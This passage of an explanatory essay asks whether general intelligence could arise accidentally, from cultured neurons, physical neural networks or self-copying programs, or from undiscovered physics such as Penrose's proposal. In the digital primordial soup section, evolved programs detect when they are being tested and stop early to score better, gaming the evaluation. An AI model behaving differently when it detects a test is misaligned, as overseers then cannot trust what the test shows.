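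The paper's use of "sentience" was controversial. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much weaker than the usual meaning. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and colleagues rejected the claims of intelligence and sentience in a response published in the same journal. The cells received only electrical pulses, and the ball and paddle existed only in the software. This does not undermine the evidence that the cells' activity changed in response to feedback, which is what matters for the accidental scenario.

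### What larger tests of nerve cells found

The strongest newer evidence comes from *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute. It used 26 cultures, each in a CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs sells. The cells controlled a simulated agent that had to find food on a 6-by-6 grid. A signal indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent turned left, turned right or moved forward depending on which of three areas on the chip was most active.

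The study describes the system as a chain of three functions:

y = d(b(e(x)))

The encoder e turns the smell into pulses, the biological network b responds, and the decoder d turns the response into a move. In the bucket experiment, the middle function stayed fixed and the readout changed. Here, the researchers fixed e and d during each trial, so any learning had to occur in b. They found almost no learning in chips without cells, or in a control where they scrambled the link between areas and moves.

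To make learning possible, the researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, frequency and timing over about 4,000 hours, and only 12 produced consistent learning. Under the worst settings, the cells still adapted, but their moves matched the smell less well over time. The best settings also worked with other cultures, so the search did not simply pick out lucky runs. The results show that adaptive tissue with an input, an output and feedback will not usually learn the intended task.

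With the best settings, the cells scored 18% to 25% higher than a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of neural network that learns by trial and error. Both learned from 150 moves, which is very few for a DQN. The task was also easy. A program could do well by following three rules: turn left when the smell is on the left, go forward when it is ahead, and otherwise turn right. Zhou and colleagues left such programs out because they wanted to compare systems that learn. The result suggests that living cells can learn quickly from little experience, not that they can outperform AI in general.

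The hardware has grown quickly since then. In August 2026 the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs switched on a rack of 20 CL1 units, according to Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026). Cortical Labs says each unit draws about 25 watts. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the total at 16 million neurons, though other reports of about 200,000 per unit would make it 4 million. The human brain has about 86 billion.

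*Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Bronwyn Thompson, October 2026) reported that 15 linked CL1 units learned better than single ones. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, October 2026) described cultured neurons controlling a robot. In another experiment, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue responded to signals from Braille letters, and the letters could be identified from the combined responses of several pieces with up to 83% accuracy (McRae, 2026, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*). A result like this need not mean that the tissue learned anything, since a trained classifier can sort the responses, as in the bucket.

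Kagan and colleagues suggested in a 2022 paper that a general intelligence made from living cells might arrive before AGI, because biological systems are so efficient. If it did, the breadth of its abilities would be the surprise, since Cortical Labs is already trying to build machines that learn. So far researchers have reported only narrow abilities.

### Training the whole machine

Reservoir computing adjusts only the readout, so it leaves most of a material's flexibility unused. Training a physical neural network instead tunes many physical parts together, such as voltages or beams of light. In software, the usual training method is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A physical device performs its calculation in one direction only and does not calculate these effects.

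Wright, Onodera and colleagues solved this in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) with a method they call physics-aware training. They send the input through the real device and measure the error in its output. A digital model of the device then estimates how each setting affected the error, and a computer adjusts the settings. They demonstrated the method on optical, electrical and mechanical systems, including a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker.

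This method can use an uncharacterised effect because the error comes from the real device and so reflects everything the device does, including effects missing from the model. Training can still succeed as long as the model's estimates point in roughly the right direction, but they become misleading if the missing effects are too strong. The method therefore still depends on a good deal of knowledge about the physics.

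Some electrical networks adjust themselves without a digital model. In *Machine learning without a processor* (2024), Sam Dillavou and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania described a circuit of transistors that act as adjustable resistors. It consists of two copies of the same network, which receive the same input. One runs freely, while the researchers nudge the output of the other slightly towards the right answer. Each element compares the voltages across it in the two copies and adjusts how easily it conducts:

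change in conductance ∝ (V_free)² − (V_nudged)²

The circuit learned XOR without a central computer calculating the changes. Of the non-living systems described here, it is the strongest candidate for learning in the material itself. But its designers built the learning rule into every element and supplied the right answers.

Researchers are still looking for better training methods. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, review the field and ask whether physical hardware could one day train AI models a thousand times larger than those of 2024. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) proposes another method.

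### Companies and scale

Several companies hope that analogue hardware will use much less energy than digital chips. Mythic and EnCharge AI make chips that multiply numbers using currents or charges. Unconventional AI, which raised $475 million in 2025, plans to use the natural behaviour of circuits for more of the computing.

Extropic and Normal Computing are developing thermodynamic computers, which use random electrical noise instead of suppressing it. At a temperature T, a physical system is more likely to be in states of low energy:

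P(x) ∝ exp(−E(x) / kT)

Here E(x) is the energy of state x, and k is a constant of nature. If engineers build a circuit with the energy E = ½ax², the average value of x² is kT/a, so they can find 1/a by measuring how much the circuit jitters. An early prototype from Normal Computing extended this idea to eight connected circuits and used them to invert small matrices, a common operation in statistics. Extropic presented a prototype chip in 2025 that generates random bits with adjustable odds. These machines depend on physicists knowing exactly how noise behaves, so an unknown effect is unlikely to go unnoticed in them.

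Most physical systems are still tiny compared with digital models. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so the comparison below uses Kimi K2, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also includes an optical computer from Microsoft and an IBM chip that stores weights in a material whose electrical resistance can be changed by heating.

| System | Year | Adjustable parts |
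|---|---|---|
| Gold-particle network | 2015 | 6 control voltages |
| Self-adjusting circuit, Pennsylvania | 2024 | 32 elements |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 2025 | 256 weights |
| IBM's analogue chip | 2023 | 35 million memory cells |
| Kimi K2 (digital) | 2025 | 1 trillion weights |

Engineers had characterised the physics of the largest non-living system more thoroughly than that of the others. IBM's researchers could use millions of cells only because they knew how each would respond, and they trained the network in software before loading it onto the chip. A disordered material has many more than six parts, but researchers cannot adjust them individually.

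Nerve cells are an exception to this pattern. If each of the 16 million neurons reported for the Singapore rack had 1,000 connections, the rack would contain 16 billion connections that can change with experience, a substantial number even by the standards of digital AI. But these cultures lack a reliable way to organise the connections, and finding signals that would teach them to cross a 6-by-6 grid took thousands of hours of testing.

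## Does intelligence arise in systems that nobody is steering?

In all these experiments, people chose the goal. Thompson scored his circuits on how well they told two tones apart, and the neurons that played Pong improved only with the right feedback. Some researchers argue that intelligence, or a first step towards it, can appear without anyone choosing a goal. If they are right, an accidental AGI would need much less help from its makers.

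### Networks that wake up

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge listed four routes to an intelligence greater than ours. One was that "large computer networks and their associated users" might wake up. People who repeat the idea often leave out the users, but including them makes it much less strange. Vinge described the internet as a tool that combined machines with millions of intelligent humans, so the network would contain plenty of intelligence from the start. The surprise would be how well the parts came to work together. A network that relied on its users' thinking would not be AGI in the sense of a machine that can do intellectual tasks by itself.

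Vinge expected the decisive step to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who took it. But he imagined those researchers adjusting the settings of an AI model, so they were already trying to build intelligence. He also described a possible future in which hardware became very powerful but never intelligent, so he did not think computing power alone would be enough.

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the internet could become a "virtual skull" for a single emerging mind (passage reproduced on organism.earth). He argues that it is not credible that machine intelligence would arise spontaneously, because engineers find it hard to achieve even with years of deliberate work. He considers a gradual version more plausible, in which many people improve search engines, data formats and software agents over many years until the network lacks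 only one ingredient, and then somebody adds it. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom also discusses ordinary organisations, which become more capable through better communication and incentives.

Bostrom's objection does not settle the question by itself, because evolution produced brains that no engineer could have designed. But evolution relied on selection, and in the gradual version people do the selecting by keeping the improvements that work. Thousands of people therefore steer the development of individual parts, even if nobody plans the whole system.

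Events since 1993 fit the gradual version better. The internet now connects billions of devices, and nobody has found a mind that arose from the connections alone. Companies deliberately trained the most general AI systems, largely on text that internet users had written for other reasons.

### Keeping options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed in *Causal Entropic Forces* that intelligent behaviour could follow from a simple physical rule. They started from an ordinary effect. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Entropy measures how many arrangements are available, and the band's pull depends on how quickly entropy changes as the band stretches. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths:

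F = T ∇S

Here S is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over a chosen period. ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and T sets the strength of the force. The system therefore moves towards positions from which it could follow more future paths.

Suppose a counter stands in a corridor of five squares and must move one square left or right each turn. Over two turns, it has two possible paths from an end square, three from the next square and four from the middle. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as treating every path as equally likely, in which case the entropy S is the logarithm of the number of paths. S rises from ln 2 at an end square to ln 4 in the middle, so the force pushes the counter towards the middle.

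Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this force to simulated objects. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, because the pole can move in more ways from an upright position. In a test modelled on animal tool use, one disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a narrow tube. Wissner-Gross told Gizmodo that the software did such things without explicit goals. In an earlier simulation of an agent on a pogo stick, the software found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation.

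Keeping options open is a goal, though a very general one. To calculate the force, the software uses the rules of the simulated world to work out where the possible paths lead. It therefore starts with a perfect model of its surroundings, which is one of the hardest things for a real machine to acquire. A rubber band needs no such model, because its pull depends only on the arrangements available now. No known force pushes matter towards positions that allow more possible futures later on. A real device would need some mechanism to predict those futures, and that ability is already a large part of intelligence.

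In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) also found a problem in the mathematics. If time advances in steps and the random pushes on a system are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount to the path entropy wherever the system starts, so ∇S is zero and there is no force. In the corridor, the force exists only because the walls remove options at the ends. In continuous time a force may remain, but Kappen argued that it depends on a quantity the original paper did not specify. The rule may be useful for writing AI software, but the simulations are not evidence that matter tends to become intelligent.

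### Programs that copy themselves

Self-copying is a more promising start, because natural selection can begin once something copies itself with occasional errors. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) studied how self-copying might begin. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and ten of these were instructions in a very simple programming language, such as "copy a byte from here to there". The computer repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated the halves again, without scoring the programs. A running program could overwrite either half.

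Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. If every string takes part once per round, 16,000 rounds is about a billion interactions. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the memory's contents, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. Takeovers were at least as common in runs without random mutations. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because the programs rewrote themselves and one another.

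Two of the same researchers later helped to revise this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises individual self-copiers, including those that die out before spreading. In a variant of the same system, the first one appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested. They then compared this with simply generating programs at random:

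| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs overwrite one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random, but about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart.)

Interaction therefore produced self-copiers only about six times faster than blind chance, and much more slowly than guessing with a sensible mix of bytes. Self-copiers still needed interaction to spread, since they can take over only by overwriting other programs. John Koza had already noticed that a random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts.

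One in 29 million is roughly the chance of guessing 25 coin flips in a row. The odds are that good because the essential part of a copier in this language can be as short as four bytes. In a variant of another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues presented was 25 bytes long. If every byte had to be right, the chance would be 1 in 2²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other copiers may exist, which would improve the odds, but none appeared in billions of executions.

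So an ability that is common in one substrate can be practically out of reach in another. An unknown physical effect could matter by making some useful operation much simpler than anyone expected. But the operation here is only copying. The programs received no information from outside their own world, so they could learn only about one another.

### From copying to solving problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided about 524,000 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as x² + 1. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs became up to three times as likely to interact with another program. It still had to copy itself, because the system did not copy programs.

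At first, selection for copying worked against problem-solving. The early copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. That number recovered only when a more compact copier took over and left room for other code. Eventually many programs could both copy themselves and calculate formulas, including some with squares and cubes.

The result depended on how the researchers had arranged the groups. About one interaction in twenty could involve a partner from any group, so code from an easy task could become the starting point for a harder one. When the groups were completely separate, they solved nothing harder than formulas without squares. Giving the whole population one task at a time did not solve the harder ones either.

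Partial credit made no significant difference, although it had been essential for Thompson. A likely reason is that a program that outputs nearly the right number may still be very different from a correct one.

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the programs were copied automatically. These programs solved more of the hard tasks, so self-copying was not the source of the problem-solving. The researchers supplied the tasks, the tests and the progression from easy problems to hard ones.

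In a minority of runs, programs did evolve an ability that nobody had asked for. The computer placed the input in a memory location during tests, but set that location to zero before ordinary interactions. These programs checked the location and stopped early if it was not zero. This saved time during tests, where the researchers had made slow answers less rewarding, without preventing the programs from copying themselves later. Like Layzell's radio circuits, they used a signal that nobody had meant to provide, but only to score better on the existing objective.

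### Surprises in a sorting program

The biologist Michael Levin argues that even very simple systems have abilities that nobody put there. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) rewrote familiar programs for putting lists of numbers in order so that each number moved itself according to a simple rule, instead of one program controlling the whole list. They also "froze" some numbers so that they would not move when the rule required it.

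They reported that the lists showed "delayed gratification", becoming less sorted for a while before getting more sorted. With bubble sort, in which neighbouring numbers swap if they are in the wrong order, their measure of this rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. They compared this behaviour to an animal's ability to move away from a goal to get around an obstacle.

The result depends heavily on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues counted how many numbers were in the right order relative to the one before. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, in which only one is, so the list appears to have gone backwards. But among all six pairs of numbers, including those that aren't neighbours, four were in the wrong order before the swap and three afterwards. Swapping two neighbours that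 are in the wrong order always removes exactly one wrong pair, whether or not other numbers are frozen. By this measure, bubble sort never goes backwards and so shows no delayed gratification.

The other surprise was clustering: when numbers in the same list followed different sorting rules, those with the same rule tended to gather together for a while, although none of the rules took account of which rule a neighbour followed. In one mixture, the share of neighbours with the same rule rose from 50% to a peak of 72%, compared with 65% in a control where the supposedly different rules were really the same. Zhang and colleagues suggested that numbers with a more efficient rule end up together because they reach their places first, and a further experiment supported this explanation. According to vladiim's forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*,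 Brett Hall objected that letting each number act for itself creates a different algorithm from the familiar one. If so, the clustering is not a hidden ability of ordinary sorting programs.

In *Ingressing Minds* (2025), Levin makes the far more radical proposal that genes and environment do not fully explain minds. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* quotes his view that "some of the causal input into mind and life originates outside the physical world". He believes that patterns from a non-physical "Platonic space" enter bodies and machines, and his essay *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* extends this idea to very simple computational systems. If he were right, a device might gain abilities that no physical law, known or unknown, could explain.

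*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026) replies that physical constraints explain the unexpected abilities, and that mathematics describes these constraints but does not cause anything. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) also rejects the Platonic space, but its argument is that mind is fundamental and that living organisms, unlike machines, can find new solutions.

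The sorting study gives Levin's larger theory little support. Zhang and colleagues chose sorting because it has no undiscovered mechanisms. The rules and the order in which the numbers move fully determine what happens, so there is nothing left for a non-physical pattern to explain. The study does show that people can overlook a system's behaviour even when they wrote all its rules, which is a mild case of unexplained computation.

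### Why have rocks and storms not become intelligent?

Energy has flowed through minerals, weather and plasmas (electrically charged gases, such as those in stars) for billions of years, and they have vast numbers of interacting parts. If complicated physics tended to become intelligent by itself, we might expect some of them to have done so. Yet the only natural general intelligence that we know of, our own, came through biological evolution. This suggests that a strange new material is unlikely to become intelligent merely because its behaviour is complicated.

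A survey of known minds fits this argument. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) compare systems by how they sense, process and act on information, and find clusters of existing systems separated by large empty regions. Their examples include cells, brains, artificial agents and groups of people working with AI, all of which are alive or made by living things. But an empty region need not be physically impossible, since evolution may never have reached it. Solé and colleagues expect combinations of humans and machines to go beyond what biology has produced.

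Rocks and storms mostly lack a way to accumulate improvements. A storm is enormous, but it dissipates within days or weeks, and the next storm inherits nothing useful from it. A crystal keeps its structure and repeats its pattern as it grows, but it has few variations that would help it last or spread. Life combined inheritance, variation and selection, yet it still took roughly four billion years to produce humans, through trial and error that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Evolution therefore shows that general intelligence can arise without anyone intending it, although the one known case needed a very long process of selection.

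One objection is that human devices create conditions that do not occur in nature. Some quantum processors run at temperatures far below those of outer space, and a modern chip has billions of almost identical switches. Occasionally something people later invented had already formed naturally, such as the nuclear reactor in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, but nothing like a computer chip has ever formed in a rock. We can therefore learn little about what chips can do from the history of minerals.

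How much this weakens the argument depends on whether people train the device. A new material on a laboratory bench with a current running through it can no more accumulate improvements than a mineral can, so nature's failures to produce intelligence are relevant to it. Those failures are very weak evidence about a material that engineers train on human language.

Another objection is that nature may contain minds that we have failed to recognise. Zhang and colleagues point out that people easily recognise intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds, but find it hard to detect in other forms. A mind that took a thousand years to finish a thought could easily escape notice. Weather forecasts provide some evidence against a hidden mind in the atmosphere, because they work well for several days by treating the air as a fluid that obeys physical equations, without assuming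 that storms have goals. Nobody has made a comparable check on most minerals or on the inside of a star. But even an undetected mind would have had to become intelligent somehow, and no known process in a star preserves useful arrangements and builds on them.

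## Could undiscovered laws of physics matter for intelligence?

Brains are the only natural systems known to have general intelligence. If that intelligence depends on an undiscovered law of physics, then ordinary chips lack something it requires, and a strange device that happened to exploit the same law might have it. Even if brains don't rely on such a law, one could still matter by allowing computers so powerful that people could find an intelligent program by brute force, without understanding it.

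### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known argument that brains use unknown physics. He started from a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and deduction rules that a computer could apply mechanically. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He constructed a statement, G(F), that in effect means "F has no proof of this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

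Penrose's argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a computer program could produce everything about numbers that human mathematicians can establish with certainty. The program amounts to a formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are reliable, so they can see that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. But F cannot prove G(F), so F does not produce everything that mathematicians can establish, which contradicts the first step.

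Penrose concluded that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. A computer can simulate the known laws of physics to any accuracy, so if he is right, the brain must depend on a law that no computer can simulate. Deutsch called this suggestion implausible.

The standard objection is to step 2. F can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A mathematician gets further than F only by knowing that F is consistent. But F would be an enormously complicated description of all human mathematical reasoning, and mathematicians might not recognise it as a description of their own reasoning. They have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege built a foundation for arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

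Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can establish in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this does not help, because assuming we can know that our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines. If so, Penrose's contradiction gives no reason to reject step 1.

Even if Penrose were right, AGI might not need new physics. Turing observed in a 1947 lecture that Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes. A program that guessed F was consistent, and adopted this as a new axiom, could prove G(F). The guess could be wrong, as Frege's was, but AGI doesn't have to be infallible, because it only has to do most of what people can do, and people make mistakes.

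### Could quantum states survive in the brain?

Penrose looked for his non-computable law in a gap in quantum theory. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of different states such as being in two places. When somebody measures it, they find only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition collapse by itself after a time of roughly

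τ ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is a constant of nature, and E is larger when the mass is arranged more differently in the two states, which makes the collapse happen sooner. He also suggested that no computer could calculate which state results.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules consist of units called tubulin, which can switch between shapes. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, perform a quantum computation and then collapse. They estimated that a billion tubulins, spread over about a thousand nerve cells, would collapse after half a second.

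However, a superposition usually breaks down much sooner, because stray particles hit the object and carry away information about its state. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long it would take in a brain. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A cell that was both firing and not firing would have all of them on both sides at once, and a single collision is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. He estimated that this superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that one in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thoughts take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the brain should behave like a non-quantum system.

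Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed about the firing cells, which play no part in their theory, but disputed the figure for microtubules. The dispute is easiest to follow from Tegmark's formula, which in simplified form is:

decoherence time ∝ a³ √T / (N s)

T is the temperature, a is the distance to the nearest stray ion, N is the number of charges in the superposition, and s is the distance between its two versions. Tegmark considered a pulse of charge travelling along the tube, in a superposition of two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the atomic nuclei in each tubulin shift by only about their own width, which is about ten million times less. This change alone would raise the estimate from 10⁻¹³ seconds to about 10⁻⁶. After further corrections, mainly for how the charges are arranged, Hagan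 and colleagues arrived at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

That is still too short to matter for most brain activity. To reach a hundredth or a tenth of a second, they had to assume that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around the microtubules ordered, and that a gel of another protein extends this protection. They also objected that in Tegmark's formula a superposition lasts longer at higher temperatures, when heat ought to destroy it faster. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper that repeated the calculation, found that this criticism came from a mistake about the relevant temperature range.

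These figures are all estimates, not measurements. Tegmark's estimate for microtubules depends on a model that the theory's supporters reject, and the longest times in their reply depend on protective mechanisms that they did not demonstrate. Tegmark's more general argument is harder to avoid. He argued that even if some part of the brain could keep a superposition going, it would have to influence the nerve cells to affect behaviour, and contact with them would destroy it. However, some quantum theories of the mind do not need long-lived superpositions. The physicist Henry Stapp replied, in a paper also called *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), that his theory relies on rapid decoherence.

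Experiments have since given some support to the ideas that microtubules show quantum effects and play a role in consciousness, but not to the idea that they act as quantum computers. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues found that tubulin fluoresces more efficiently under ultraviolet light when it is assembled into microtubules. This fits a known quantum effect, superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together. The same year, Khan and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, followed by an anaesthetic gas. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness than they did without the drug. Michael Wiest, who led that work, argued in 2025 that such results support a quantum theory of consciousness.

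Neither experiment tested Penrose's new law. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but microtubules also carry supplies around the cell, so a drug that alters them could affect the brain in many ordinary ways. The fluorescence is less closely connected to the theory, because it involves ultraviolet light and lasts a tiny fraction of the time a thought takes. At most, it is an uncharacterised effect in a biological material.

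### How much room is left for a new law?

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know all the basic laws that matter for everyday objects, including brains and computer chips. He made the case in a 2010 essay and more formally in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Everyday matter consists of electrons and atomic nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism, the nuclear forces and gravity. A new law could change how this matter behaves only through a new particle or force that acts on electrons or nuclei.

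In quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, an interaction can run in more than one direction. If an unknown particle could bounce off an electron, then an electron colliding with its antiparticle could produce the unknown particle, at a rate that depends on the strength of that interaction. Physicists have collided particles for decades at energies trillions of times greater than those of chemical reactions. Any particle they have missed must be too heavy to make, be too short-lived to matter, or interact so weakly with ordinary matter that it would pass through a brain with almost no effect.

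Laboratory measurements imply that any new force with a range longer than about a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. The gravitational pull between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electric force between them, so such a force would not noticeably affect a nerve cell or a transistor.

Carroll says the argument does not cover dark matter, black holes or the early universe. It also does not imply that physicists can work out everything that follows from the known laws, and he gives high-temperature superconductivity as an example of something they cannot yet explain. The argument is therefore strong evidence against an undiscovered law in a laboratory device, but it does not rule out uncharacterised effects or unexplained computation.

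It also assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework at everyday energies. Penrose disputes this, since he wants to change the rules of quantum theory rather than add a particle, so his idea needs separate tests. In the simplest version of gravity-driven collapse, charged particles would jiggle and give off faint radiation. In 2021, Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation in a laboratory deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They found too little of it, which ruled out that version. The result does not rule out Penrose's own proposal, partly because he does not specify how the collapse unfolds.

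### What AI on ordinary chips has shown

The performance of AI systems in 2026 is more direct evidence about whether intelligence needs new physics. Mathematics is especially relevant because Penrose chose it as the clearest case of an ability beyond computation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), an OpenAI model using 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with help from the company's model Claude.

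These systems do their mathematics by computation alone, because they run on digital chips, where an undiscovered law of physics could show up only as a fault.

This does not refute Penrose's argument as he stated it. He claimed that people can see the truth of statements beyond the reach of any formal system. Many of the new results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a formal system can produce such proofs. But his argument mattered for AI because it suggested that machines would lack the insight that real mathematics requires. Machines now solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so any ability people have beyond computation seems to matter little for mathematical research.

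The models learned from human writing and may have borrowed human insight from it, but no one had written down a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for them to copy. The models also have limits. *Open No More* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, under a tenth of those it had given its AI. Human mathematicians also fail at most famous problems, so the AI's failures are hardly a sign that it lacks some undiscovered physics.

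All this concerns what machines can do, whereas Penrose and Hameroff's theory is mainly about consciousness. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that a machine has experiences or that it lacks them. Someone could consistently believe that consciousness needs new physics and that AGI does not.

### Could a new law make hard problems easy?

Even if intelligence does not need new physics, new physics might offer a shortcut to it. The reason some problems are hard for every existing computer helps explain how.

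Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is far harder, because there are too many possible groups to try and nobody knows a much faster method. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. The friendship puzzle is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

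Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no program can solve NP-complete problems quickly. A physical object might still do so if it did something that no program can simulate efficiently. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) surveys the candidates, including soap bubbles.

Suppose you want to connect several points with lines of the smallest possible total length, and you can add junctions anywhere. A version of this problem is NP-complete. According to computer science folklore, if you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the soap film solves the problem in moments by pulling itself into the shortest network, because that has the least energy. Two researchers even argued from this that P equals NP.

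Aaronson tried the soap-film experiment with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, using three to seven pegs. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but often failed to with more. The same pegs could give different networks on different dips, and sometimes the film left a peg out. When it failed, it had settled into an arrangement that any small change would make worse, even though a much better one existed. Similarly, a rock stuck in a mountain crevice would have to roll uphill before it could reach the valley. Other materials that settle into low-energy states have the same problem. Natural proteins fold reliably, probably because evolution favoured those that do, but an artificial protein designed to represent a hard puzzle would not have that advantage.

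Quantum computers do better, but apparently not well enough. They can hold a superposition of all 2ⁿ candidate solutions to a problem with n unknown bits, but a measurement gives only one of them. In 1994 Bennett and colleagues showed that a quantum computer that tests candidates without using the problem's structure needs about 2ⁿᐟ² tests. For 100 bits, this reduces roughly 10³⁰ tests to 10¹⁵, but the number of tests still doubles with every two extra bits.

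The limit exists because the equations of quantum theory are linear, and a new law might change that. In a method worked out by Abrams and Lloyd, a quantum computer tests all the n-bit candidates in superposition and condenses the results into a single quantum bit. The bit is in the state 0 if no candidate works and differs from 0 by about one part in 2ⁿ if one does, which is far too little to detect. A suitable nonlinear operation could double the difference repeatedly, so that for 100 bits about 100 repetitions would reveal it. But Aaronson points out that the operation might also double every tiny error. Most nonlinear versions of quantum theory would also allow signals to travel faster than light.

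Time travel would be more powerful still. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, which are paths that lead back to their own past, but nobody has observed one. Deutsch proposed in 1991 that whatever goes round such a loop has to come out the same as it went in. A programmer could use this by sending a number x round the loop and applying a rule that leaves x unchanged if it is a solution to a problem and otherwise adds 1, going back to 0 after the last number.

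Suppose the candidates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only 2 is a solution. If 0 went in, 1 would come out, which Deutsch's condition forbids. The numbers 1 and 3 would also come out changed. Only 2 would come out unchanged, so the loop has to contain 2, and the programmer can read off the answer after a single test. The same method would work with 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

A more elaborate rule would solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports that Aaronson and John Watrous showed PSPACE to be the limit for a computer with a time loop, whether or not the computer is quantum.

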